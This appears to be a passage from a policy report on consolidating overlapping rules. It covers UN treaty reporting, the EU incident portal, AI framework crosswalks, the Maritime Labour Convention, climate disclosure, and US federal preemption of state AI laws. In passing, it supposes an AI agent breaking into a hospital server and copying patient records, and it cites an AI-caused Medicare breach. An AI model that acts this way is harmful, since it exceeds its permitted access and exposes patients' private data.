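The share of fully compliant states is also a harsh measure, because a single late report makes a state fail. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of being up to date on any one treaty, independently of the others. It would have a 33% chance of being fully compliant with five treaties, and only a 13% chance with nine. Adding treaties would therefore lower this figure even if states complied with each treaty as often as before. Using it as evidence of treaty congestion requires first checking the rates for individual treaties.

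### Meeting time, training and shorter forms

Simpler reports, training and more meeting time affect the backlog differently:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + reports received − reports reviewed

Simpler forms and training should increase the backlog by leading states to submit more reports, while more meeting time reduces it by letting committees review more. A shrinking backlog is therefore poor evidence that simpler forms worked.

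Meeting time accounts for nearly all the early improvement. The resolution added 20.6 weeks a year to a previous total of about 76, an increase of 27%. In 2015 the committees completed 173 reviews of state reports, 26% more than in 2013. They reviewed about as many reports per week of meetings as before, so there is no sign that shorter documents sped them up. (Some of the extra weeks went to individual complaints, so the match is rough.)

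The number of reports submitted didn't clearly increase. Between 2009–2012 and 2012–2015, the average received per year rose for four committees and fell for the other five. Most of the later period came before the new word limits and training, however, so these figures can't show that those measures failed. The training programme had 16 staff and had directly helped officials from 26 countries by mid-2016. The United Nations acknowledged that this hadn't yet produced more reports, mainly because a report can take a year or longer to prepare. The later compliance rate is more discouraging because it came after states had several more years to prepare reports.

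States also made limited use of the common core document. Between 2011 and 2015, 83 states, well under half, submitted one. The document can run to 42,400 words, twice the limit for a periodic report, so a state that belongs to only two or three treaties may save little work by writing one. States could update an old version with a short addendum, but only six did.

The committees could keep up with their reviews only because so many states didn't submit their reports. Reviewing the 569 overdue reports would take about 219 weeks. The committees had roughly 60 to 66 weeks a year for state reports in the years after the resolution, so clearing the backlog would take more than three years even if no new reports arrived.

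More recent events help separate the causes. According to *UNGA78*, by the Geneva-based human rights group ISHR, seven treaty bodies had made the simplified procedure their default or a permanent option by the General Assembly's 78th session, which opened in 2023. The UN's financial problems then led to severe cuts in meeting time and the cancellation of whole sessions. ISHR describes a backlog of 54 reports, a delay of nearly five years. In *At a Crossroads* (2026), a group of NGOs called the situation a "profound crisis". Simplified reporting continued through these cuts, so a report may now be easier to write but still wait years for a review.

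The United Nations reported in 2024 that the committees' chairs had also discussed a fixed eight-year calendar of reviews. This could help national officials more than another cut in word limits, because they could spread the work out. But the committees would need enough meeting weeks to keep to the calendar.

### The EU's single entry point

For incident reports, the European Commission has proposed a shared portal. In November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that includes a "single entry point". A company would report an incident there once, and the portal would pass the information to each responsible authority. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The proposal joins reporting duties under five laws:

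- NIS2, on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy and health
- the GDPR, on personal data
- DORA, on digital resilience in finance
- the eIDAS Regulation, on electronic identity and trust services
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, on disruptions to essential services

The AI Act isn't one of them. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a German hospital's server and copies patient records. The hospital could use the portal to report both the intrusion and the loss of personal data. If the developer had to report the same event under the AI Act, it would report separately to the AI Office. Officials would still have to connect the two reports. This matters because a victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, as in the Medicare breach.

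The portal would remove repeated submissions but leave most of the definitions and deadlines in the five laws unchanged. The main exception is the GDPR, under which companies would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The higher threshold would eliminate some reports altogether, so a fall in the total number of reports after the reform wouldn't measure how much work the portal had saved.

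The Commission put its main AI amendments in a separate bill, which negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, but that agreement didn't create the entry point. The entry point can't be in use yet, even if its own bill has become law. The proposal allows 18 months to build it after the law takes effect, and that period would have lasted until May 2027 had the bill become law on the day the Commission published it.

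### One requirement through three AI frameworks

Companies can reuse AI compliance work across instruments without waiting for regulators to act. The best-developed crosswalks, which match one instrument's requirements to another's, connect ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and road traffic, and differ from the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

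In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) built a crosswalk for AI in transport. They split the three instruments into 154 obligations and grouped these into 12 shared controls. They merged two obligations only if both concerned the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register, and required the same action on it. The shared control had to meet the stricter obligation, or both if each was stricter in a different way.

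Risk assessment is one example. Clause 6.1 of the ISO standard requires an organisation to plan how it will identify and deal with risks. Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. NIST's MAP 5 covers the likelihood and size of a system's effects. Butt and colleagues treat the Act as the strictest of the three because it is binding and requires continuous work, so the shared control requires a risk register that staff keep up to date while the system is in use.

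If a camera system that detects pedestrians at a junction performs badly at dusk, its operator writes an entry recording the hazard, its likelihood and possible harm, the error rate that should trigger an alarm, and the planned fix. An ISO auditor can use the entry to check that the operator's process works. The operator can also use it to support its technical file for the AI Act and refer to it in its NIST assessment. The operator writes one entry instead of three, but still has to test the camera at dusk.

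### Fewer documents in the transport study

Butt and colleagues then counted documents in four invented transport systems, comparing a company that keeps separate files for each instrument with one that uses the crosswalk.

| Invented system | Separate documents | Shared documents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| City junction | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
| Highway corridor | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
| Bus corridor | 36 | 18 | 50.0% |
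| Rural junction | 16 | 12 | 25.0% |

The smallest system saves the least, both in number and as a percentage. If that held for real companies, crosswalks would mostly help operators with more complicated systems.

The researchers wrote the list of 37 separate documents themselves. With a list of 33, the reduction for the city junction would be 39.4%, and with 41 it would be 51.2%. No transport operator supplied data or reviewed the scenarios. A real company might already use one risk register for everything and would then save less. The merged documents may also be longer, so 46% fewer documents doesn't necessarily mean 46% less work.

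Their software found no broken links between obligations, controls and documents, which confirms that the catalogue is internally consistent but not that it matches the instruments. For example, the catalogue cites ISO controls numbered as high as A.18, although the standard's list ends at A.10. Butt and colleagues plan to have independent practitioners code a sample of the obligations, which should catch such errors.

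The study also didn't measure safety. An operator could cut its files from 37 to 20 without fixing a camera that fails to detect pedestrians at dusk. To test whether the crosswalk made conduct safer, a researcher would have to check whether operators that used it found hazards earlier, fixed more of them or had fewer accidents than similar operators that didn't.

Any saving on the EU side is also mostly in the future. The May 2026 agreement postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). A company that prepares now gains time, but may have to revise its crosswalk if the rules or technical standards change again.

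### What a common report can leave out

A common report can end up covering only what all the instruments share. The World Heritage Centre raised a version of this objection when it warned that a biodiversity form didn't fit a treaty that also protects cultural sites. Replies from the biodiversity and CITES secretariats suggest that a common report can also grow too long. Both wanted additions, so a form that satisfied every secretariat might have saved little work.

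Dhiman warns that crosswalks between AI instruments can imply that the instruments are interchangeable. The ISO standard applies to an organisation's management system, while the AI Act regulates particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. A hospital could therefore have excellent procedures under the ISO standard and still use a diagnostic system that fails the Act's accuracy requirements. The instruments also define risk differently. The Act mostly categorises a system's risk by its intended purpose, whereas NIST expects an organisation to assess risk in context.

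The transport crosswalk, for example, places NIST's MAP 5.2 under risk assessment, with the risk register as the main evidence. But MAP 5.2 is about having staff and procedures to keep in regular contact with the people involved with a system and use their feedback on its effects. A company could keep a thorough register without talking to any of them. The crosswalk would still show the requirement as covered, and nobody reading the summary would notice the omission.

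Such losses are hard to detect, as Butt and colleagues' own figures show. They tried merging the 12 controls into eight, combining risk assessment with risk treatment, and the design of human oversight with the ability to stop the system. The score for consolidation rose from 92.2% to 94.8%, and their other structural measures didn't change. A company that judged a crosswalk by that score would prefer the merged version, even though it blurs the difference between finding a danger and acting on it.

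The objection therefore holds for a single form that contains only shared questions, but is much weaker against a shared core with compulsory supplements. The Pacific form had this structure, as does human rights reporting. Butt and colleagues also kept some provisions separate, including the AI Act's permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, which has no equivalent in the other two instruments. Supplements reduce the saving, and each authority has to check that companies complete them properly.

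Incident reports for frontier AI would suit this structure. California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office could share a core set of questions covering the model's name, the time of discovery, what happened and who was harmed, and each could add its own. They would have to agree on when a company must complete the core. If they required it only for events that meet all four definitions of an incident, the narrower American definitions would limit what companies report. Requiring it for events that meet any of the definitions would keep the EU's broader coverage and give the three states information that their own laws don't require.

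## Replacing several instruments with one

Full consolidation replaces several instruments with one, whereas common reports leave them all in force. An actor then has a single set of duties, definitions and deadlines. This can remove more duplication than shared staff or shared forms, but someone has to renegotiate the content. Suppose a federal law replaced the duties to report AI incidents in California and Illinois. Its drafters could keep California's 15-day deadline, Illinois's 72-hour deadline or neither, and they would face a similar choice for every definition and fine. Each old duty could survive, become stricter or optional, or disappear. If the new law required less, compliance might be higher for that reason alone.

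### The Maritime Labour Convention

Seafarers often work on ships owned by a company in one country and registered in another, so their home governments can do little about their pay or cabins. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted dozens of texts on seafarers' working conditions from 1920 onwards. Many were out of date, and many had few ratifications. *'Beyond the State'* (Sampson, 2022) cites earlier research which found that ten never came into force.

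In 2001 shipowners' and seafarers' organisations jointly asked the ILO to combine as much as possible in a single text. Lloyd's List reported that the ILO consulted both sides on which old instruments to keep and which to drop. The ILO's conference adopted the resulting Maritime Labour Convention in February 2006 by 314 votes to none. The Convention absorbed 37 binding texts, according to the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 (MLC, 2006) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2015). The ILO's *Compendium of Maritime Labour Instruments* (2026) gives the figure as 68 out of 72 because it also counts non-binding recommendations.

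Negotiators won this support partly by making some duties optional. Part A of the Convention's code contains mandatory standards, while Part B contains guidelines that governments must consider but need not follow. Port inspectors don't check compliance with Part B. According to the ILO, negotiators moved many detailed provisions of the older conventions there because keeping them mandatory could have deterred countries from ratifying. Governments can also meet most of the mandatory standards in a different way if the result is "substantially equivalent".

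The changeover left no period without rules. A country remains bound by the older conventions it has accepted until the new one takes effect for it, and a country that doesn't ratify the new one stays bound by the older ones.

The Convention took effect on 20 August 2013, a year after 30 countries with at least 33% of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it. By March 2015 it had 66 parties with more than 80% of tonnage, and by 2026 it had 112 with more than 96%. Tonnage is a sensible measure of coverage because a few countries register most of the world's ships, but it doesn't show how many ships follow the rules.

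### Certificates and port inspections

The owner of a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages must write a plan for complying with the Convention. The captain carries out the plan and keeps records. The flag state, or a private organisation acting for it, checks that the plan works and issues a Maritime Labour Certificate. The ship carries the certificate and a declaration of compliance.

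When the ship calls at a port in another ratifying country, an inspector checks these papers first. The inspector looks more closely if the papers are faulty, the crew has complained or there is some other reason for suspicion. The inspector can then order the owner to fix a problem before departure, at the next port or within 14 days, or can detain the ship if the problem is hazardous (Fotteler, Andrioti Bygvraa and Jensen, 2020, *The impact of the Maritime Labor Convention*). Ships from non-ratifying countries must meet the same standards and can expect more thorough inspections, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in one of those countries.

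The oldest inspection group is the Paris MoU, through which European countries and Canada coordinate their port inspections. In the Convention's first year, its members detained 113 ships for breaches of the new rules, 17.4% of all their detentions, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Reports 113 MLC Detentions in First Year* (2014). Only members that had ratified the Convention by August 2012 could inspect for such breaches that year.

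Breaches of the Convention made up 7.4% of the deficiencies inspectors recorded in the first year. In 2025 the share was about 21% (10,734 of 51,797), based on figures in the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). More countries now inspect under the Convention, and inspectors used to record some of the same problems under an older one, so the increase doesn't show that conditions got worse. The overall detention rate, which also covers safety and pollution, fell from about 3.9% in 2016 to 3.0% in 2019 but reached 4.18% in 2025. The Paris MoU found no single area of non-compliance behind the rise.

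Fotteler and colleagues looked for an effect in seven regional inspection groups from 2010 to 2017. They expected recorded deficiencies in working and living conditions to rise after 2013, as inspectors paid more attention, and then fall as conditions improved. Instead, the average share of deficiencies involving these conditions rose from 8.5% to 11.7% over the full period. Total deficiencies fell in six of the seven regions, but the total also includes other kinds of deficiency, such as those in fire doors and navigation equipment. Fotteler and colleagues concluded that the statistics showed no clear effect and could not establish causation.

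They also cite their own 2018 pilot study, which found that the Convention had greatly increased paperwork for many seafarers. The new certificates came with new records to keep, so replacing 37 texts with one doesn't guarantee less work for the people who carry out the rules.

### Whether seafarers gained from consolidation or enforcement

The best evidence of improvement concerns abandoned crews. Under the Convention, an owner abandons a seafarer by failing to pay for the journey home, leaving the seafarer without necessary support, or otherwise cutting ties, for example by paying no wages for two months. Abandoned crews often can't enter the country where the ship is docked, so they can be stuck on board without enough food or water.

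Sampson analysed 377 abandonments of cargo ships in ILO records from January 2004 to June 2019. She compared cases from before and after the Convention took effect for each ship's flag state.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved within a year of abandonment | 21.4% | 69.2% |
| Took two years or more to resolve | 68.9% | 11.5% |
| Flag state met its responsibilities | 11.4% | 35.8% |

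Part of the improvement may only reflect when the data end. A ship abandoned in 2018 could not have waited two years by June 2019, so recent cases can't appear among the slowest. The comparison also has no control group, and shipping changed in other ways over those fifteen years. Still, the gap in cases resolved within a year is large, and the end date affects fewer of the cases in that comparison.

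Sampson attributes much of the change to a rule on financial security. Ships must have insurance or similar cover that pays for an abandoned crew's food, fuel, journey home and up to four months of unpaid wages. The insurer pays more the longer the crew is stranded, so it has a reason to settle quickly. The ILO added this rule to the 2006 text through an amendment adopted in 2014. The amendment took effect in January 2017, more than three years after the consolidated Convention did.

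So the insurance rule probably helped abandoned crews more than consolidation did. Splitting the cases at January 2017 would test this. If cases from 2013 to 2016 took nearly as long as earlier ones, merging the texts had little effect on its own. Port inspections are a less likely explanation because an ILO convention from 1976 had already provided for them, although the labour certificate was new.

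Consolidation still made the insurance rule easier to spread. Under the Convention's simplified procedure, an amendment to the detailed code can bind nearly all parties within three to four years, because a government is bound unless it objects. Under the old system, the ILO might have had to adopt a separate convention and wait for each country to ratify it. By ratifying the package, governments also accepted many rules they had resisted for decades.

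Enforcement remains patchy. In 2020 the crew of the *General Shikhlinsky* had gone unpaid for months when the owner abandoned the ship in Italy. The ship had apparently called in Spain, where the Convention was in force, without inspectors catching the problem. The Paris MoU's members checked wages and employment contracts in a late 2024 campaign and detained only 30 of 3,863 ships (0.8%) as a result, but a check that begins with documents can miss wages that were recorded but never paid. IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* calls flag states' obligations the "weakest link" and connects a surge in abandonments with registries open to owners from any country.

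Europe's AI Act resembles the port system in that it applies to any developer that sells there, whatever its home government has accepted. But a port inspector can examine a cabin or interview a sailor in an afternoon, while checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes specialised staff and access to the model. A single AI instrument would therefore not make inspection as easy as it is in ports.

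### Climate disclosure standards

Company reports on climate risk are a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks, because investors and regulators rely on documents that companies write about themselves. By 2020, companies could choose among several voluntary frameworks. The best known came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended 11 disclosures, such as how a company's board oversees climate risks and how much greenhouse gas the company emits. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) had separate metrics for each industry, and other bodies had their own standards or questionnaires.

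In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board in January 2022 and the organisation behind SASB's standards that August. It published its first two standards in June 2023, and the TCFD disbanded in October. The consolidation was incomplete because the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards focus on companies' effects on the world, stayed independent, and the EU wrote its own standards.

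The ISSB's climate standard incorporated the TCFD's recommendations and added more detailed requirements. However, its draft would have made industry metrics based on SASB's standards mandatory, and the final version made them guidance that companies have to consider, much like Part B of the Maritime Labour Convention.

Disclosure had already improved before the change. The TCFD's last status report, from 2023, found that 58% of the large companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11 disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% made all 11. Most of these companies reported while the separate frameworks still existed, so the single standard can't have caused the rise.

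The IFRS Foundation's first progress report, in 2024, gave lower figures for the 2023 financial year, with 44% of companies making at least five disclosures and 2% to 3% making all 11. These figures don't show that consolidation made reporting worse, because the Foundation reviewed a different and larger group of companies and the new standard applied only to financial years starting in 2024 or later. Both reports also counted which topics companies covered, which is a limited measure of quality because a company that describes its climate risks in general terms can get the same credit as one that gives figures an investor can check.

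National rules make the later results hard to interpret. The ISSB can't require companies to use its standards, so each country decides whether to adopt them. By June 2025, the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or used the standards or were working towards doing so. Britain had already required many companies to follow the TCFD's recommendations before the ISSB published anything. The EU introduced its broader standards for the 2024 financial year, then began reducing their coverage in 2025. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

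The most useful comparison would come from a country that replaced a mandatory TCFD rule with the ISSB standard. Because reporting was compulsory before and after the switch, a change in its quality would be better evidence of the new standard's effect. In a country with no earlier mandate, any improvement could come from companies having to report for the first time.

### One AI institution or many

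The same choice arises for institutions. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out much of the debate in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which predates all the current frontier AI laws. They looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies.

Two of their arguments favour a central institution. It can have more political power, as the World Trade Organization has had compared with the many separate environmental treaties. It can also save governments the cost of attending and reporting to many bodies, which is the concern behind the term "treaty congestion".

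Their main counterargument is that a central institution can be slow and hard to change. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the larger membership wasn't the only reason they took longer. Central institutions also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide participation, because governments can refuse to join a strict agreement.

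Cihon and colleagues thought a single body's effect on forum shopping would depend on its design. A single body gives governments fewer forums to choose from, but having a choice can also help them get around a body that has stopped working. They concluded that a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and it has persisted so far.

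To address the participation problem, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country's AI regulation met minimum standards (*International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Participating countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. As with port inspections, market access would give governments a reason to join. But participating countries might hesitate to exclude a country with a leading AI industry because of its importance to them.

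Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued instead in *Global AI governance* (2024) that geopolitical competition makes a strong new central body unlikely, and that governments should strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better. This is politically easier, but it leaves governments with most of the overlapping meetings and reports.

A national AI agency would not require persuading sovereign states, but it raises other objections. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that dozens of existing agencies already have relevant expertise, and that an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and in effect replace Congress as a legislator. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The objection to broad power is weaker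 against an agency that deals only with frontier models. But that agency may be at greater risk of capture, because it would depend on the handful of developers it regulates for information and perhaps for staff.

In the summer of 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who made the "regulatory debt" argument in December 2026, reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the SEC's supervision. AI has no comparable federal statute or agency, so a similar body would mostly enforce standards that developers had helped write.

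Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency that would cover safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that rules for only a few frontier developers would miss the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search. They also criticise what the executive branch has done without a statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A statute would make such decisions more predictable and easier to challenge.

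The proposed agency would reduce overlap only if Congress also transferred or repealed existing duties. If those duties stayed in place, companies would have one more regulator to answer to. A wide remit could also recreate staff strain inside the agency, as happened at England's Environment Agency. AI safety work would then compete with consumer complaints and merger reviews for staff time.

### Federal moves to displace state AI laws

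In the United States, the debate over consolidation is mostly about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Congress can set a floor, which guarantees minimum protection but leaves some overlap because states can add stricter rules. A ceiling removes more of the overlap but prohibits those stricter rules.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties in their place | Outcome |
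|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and pressure through federal funding | None, but officials were to propose a national framework | Signed, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws aimed at the development of AI models | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Bipartisan draft, which House Democrats rejected within hours |
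| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in mid-September |

The 2025 moratorium shows why critics object to displacing state laws without replacing them. The House passed it before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law. If the Senate had agreed, those states probably could not have enforced the main duties in their later laws, and no federal law would have required safety frameworks or incident reports instead. Developers would have had fewer duties as well as fewer instruments to comply with.

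The 2026 drafts are different because they offer federal rules in return for limits on state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face semi-annual audits, twice as often as Illinois will require, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

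Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These objections concern different losses, since a federal audit could replace a state audit but would not help a consumer whose state could no longer enforce an unrelated protection.

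The Senate proposal would go further on safety than the state laws, which rely mainly on publication, reporting and, in Illinois, audits. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and a federal power to block unsafe models. If officials had the expertise and independence to use that power, one federal law could protect people better than all three state laws together.

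None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. They compete with dozens of others (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The case for one national rule is strongest where state laws require the same thing in different forms, because a single rule could save work without reducing protection. Developers release the same model in every state, and Californians gain little safety from a second incident report in another format. A federal regulator could also collect incident reports from the whole country and hire specialists whom a small state office could not afford.

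Replacing several instruments with one could also reduce the chance of catching a breach. To match the three independent regulators in the earlier example, a single federal regulator would have to notice about two-thirds of breaches. That share would be lower if the state offices tend to miss the same breaches. But if the only regulator had too little money or political support, no other regulator could act.

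A ceiling would also prevent some useful state experiments. Illinois added audits to duties California already imposed, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon begin designating independent organisations to verify AI risks. If these approaches work, Congress could copy them. A three-year freeze could stop states from trying them while models are changing quickly.

Whether displacement lowers protection therefore depends on what replaces each duty and when. If state laws lapsed on the day a federal bill passed but the federal rules took effect 18 months later, developers would be bound by neither in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by applying the Maritime Labour Convention's transition rule, which would keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

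## Accepting compliance with one instrument as compliance with another

A government can reduce duplication without repealing anything by writing a recognition clause into its law, which accepts compliance with another body's rules as compliance with its own. Such clauses are one form of what Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call regulatory interoperability, meaning intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They also note that companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance with so many rules. One audit that several authorities accept could help.

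### How a recognition clause works

Suppose that Congress passed a law requiring developers to report AI incidents to a federal agency. Under the clauses in the three state AI laws, a developer could use it in place of the state rule as follows:

1. A state agency compares the federal rule with the state's own and decides whether it is strict enough.
2. If so, the agency designates the federal rule as an alternative for particular state duties.
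3. The developer declares to the state that it will follow the federal rule.
4. As long as it does, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state duties.
5. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law.

A state that accepts compliance with another instrument gives up its own wording but keeps its power to punish. Federal preemption would take that power away, while a crosswalk doesn't require any regulator to accept a company's evidence.

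### The clauses in California, New York and Illinois

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the Attorney General |
| Power or duty to designate | "may adopt regulations" | "may adopt regulations" | "shall designate" |
| State duties covered | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, safety framework and audit |
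| If the federal text no longer qualifies | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

Both states accept compliance with a federal text only if it sets standards for incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. California's wording comes from the copy of the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack, and New York's from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry.

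Illinois's clause covers more duties, which makes it harder to use. Under the final Act, a single federal text must meet every condition, including a requirement for independent audits. A federal law that required only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, even for incident reports.

The audit condition goes further than Illinois's own audit. The federal text must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. Illinois's audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. An Illinois auditor would check whether the framework explains how the company responds to incidents, but the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the company reported them on time.

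The Illinois Act doesn't define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule that copied the states' definition of an incident and set a 72-hour deadline would pass the reporting test in all three states. With a 15-day deadline, it would match California's but probably fail in New York and Illinois. It is harder to judge a rule that is weaker on one point and stronger on another, such as one with a 96-hour deadline that also covers any unauthorised intrusion by a model. The states would receive reports they don't get now, including on cases like the Medicare breach, but up to a day later than New York and Illinois allow. Officials could accept such a rule if they compare the rules as a whole, but would have to reject it if they compare them point by point.

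No federal standard appears to have qualified so far. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster described designation as something the states would do in future. The White House Accord, issued four weeks later, doesn't meet the conditions because it contains no standards for reporting incidents. Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the administration's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. That instruction could become a qualifying standard if the government issued it as a regulation or guidance document with definitions and deadlines as strict as the states'. Illinois's "shall designate" has no effect until such a text exists.

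### When the federal rule changes or nobody enforces it

All three clauses specify what the agency must do if a federal text stops meeting the conditions, but a weakened rule could still count as compliance for a while. California and New York would have to revoke a regulation, which takes time. Illinois only has to update its website, but the Act sets no deadline for that.

A federal rule can qualify even if nobody enforces it, because the conditions concern what the rule's text requires. The states can then act on a breach, since breaking the designated federal rule also breaks state law, but they have to find out about it first.

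New York's version handles this better than Illinois's. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a developer using a federal standard in New York must send the state office the same reports at the same time. The developer writes each report only once, and New York has a chance to notice a problem that the federal agency ignores. Illinois's clause has no such requirement, so if the federal agency kept the reports to itself, Illinois might have the power to sue but not know that it had a case.

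Recognition can also give a voluntary text legal force, because the clauses accept federal guidance documents as well as laws. A developer that chose to rely on designated guidance would violate the Illinois Act by falling short of it, even though the federal government couldn't fine the developer for the same failure. The Act's own fines might not cover every such failure, because its penalty section lists particular breaches, such as failing to report an incident or to have an audit. Falling short of a federal duty with no equivalent on that list could be a violation without a clear penalty.

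### What signing the EU Code of Practice proves

Signing the EU Code of Practice proves only that a company has promised to follow it. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but the Code says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The AI Act gives more weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, than to codes of practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers can rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists, but this doesn't give them the same presumption.

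In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code an adequate way to show compliance. They assessed the document and didn't certify any signatory. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Act lets it take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

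A signatory that skips the Code's outside evaluations can't use its signature as a defence. A signatory that carries out every measure has strong evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission could still find that its technical documentation leaves out something required. Meta, which didn't sign, has to explain its own method of complying to the AI Office, so refusing to sign may add to its paperwork.

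The Code also has no formal effect in the United States. A developer can reuse its European risk assessment in California, but it can't declare that following the Code satisfies SB 53, because the three state clauses accept only federal texts.

### One audit for five medical-device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is the best-developed case of several regulators accepting a single audit. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States piloted it from 2014 to 2016 and began full operation in 2017. Before the program, each regulator inspected factories, or required audits of them, to check whether manufacturers had reliable procedures for designing, making and monitoring their devices.

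Under the programme, a manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditor works through a common list of tasks based on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and also checks the requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. It grades each failure from 1 to 5 and must report the most serious ones to the regulators within five working days. The cycle lasts three years, with a full audit at the start and a smaller one in each of the next two years.

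All five regulators can use the same report, but they use it differently:

| Regulator | Use of the audit |
|---|---|
| Australia | Evidence when it assesses a manufacturer's procedures |
| Brazil | Can replace its own inspection before it certifies a factory |
| Canada | Compulsory for licensing all but the lowest-risk devices |
| Japan | Can reduce or replace on-site inspection |
| United States | Replaces routine inspections, but not those prompted by a suspected problem |

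Each of them kept the final decision on whether a product can be sold. The United States also kept its power to inspect a factory when it has a specific concern, so it can still catch a mistake by the auditor.

Several thousand factories had joined by the early 2020s. Much of this growth came from Canada's decision to make the audit compulsory from January 2019, so the number that joined is weak evidence that manufacturers found it worthwhile.

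The time a manufacturer saves depends on how many of the countries it sells in. If, to use invented numbers, a separate audit takes four days per country and the single audit takes six because it covers more requirements, a company that sells in three of the countries saves six days, while one that sells only in Canada loses two. Small Canadian suppliers complained about longer and more expensive audits, and the regulators later allowed shorter ones for some small companies.

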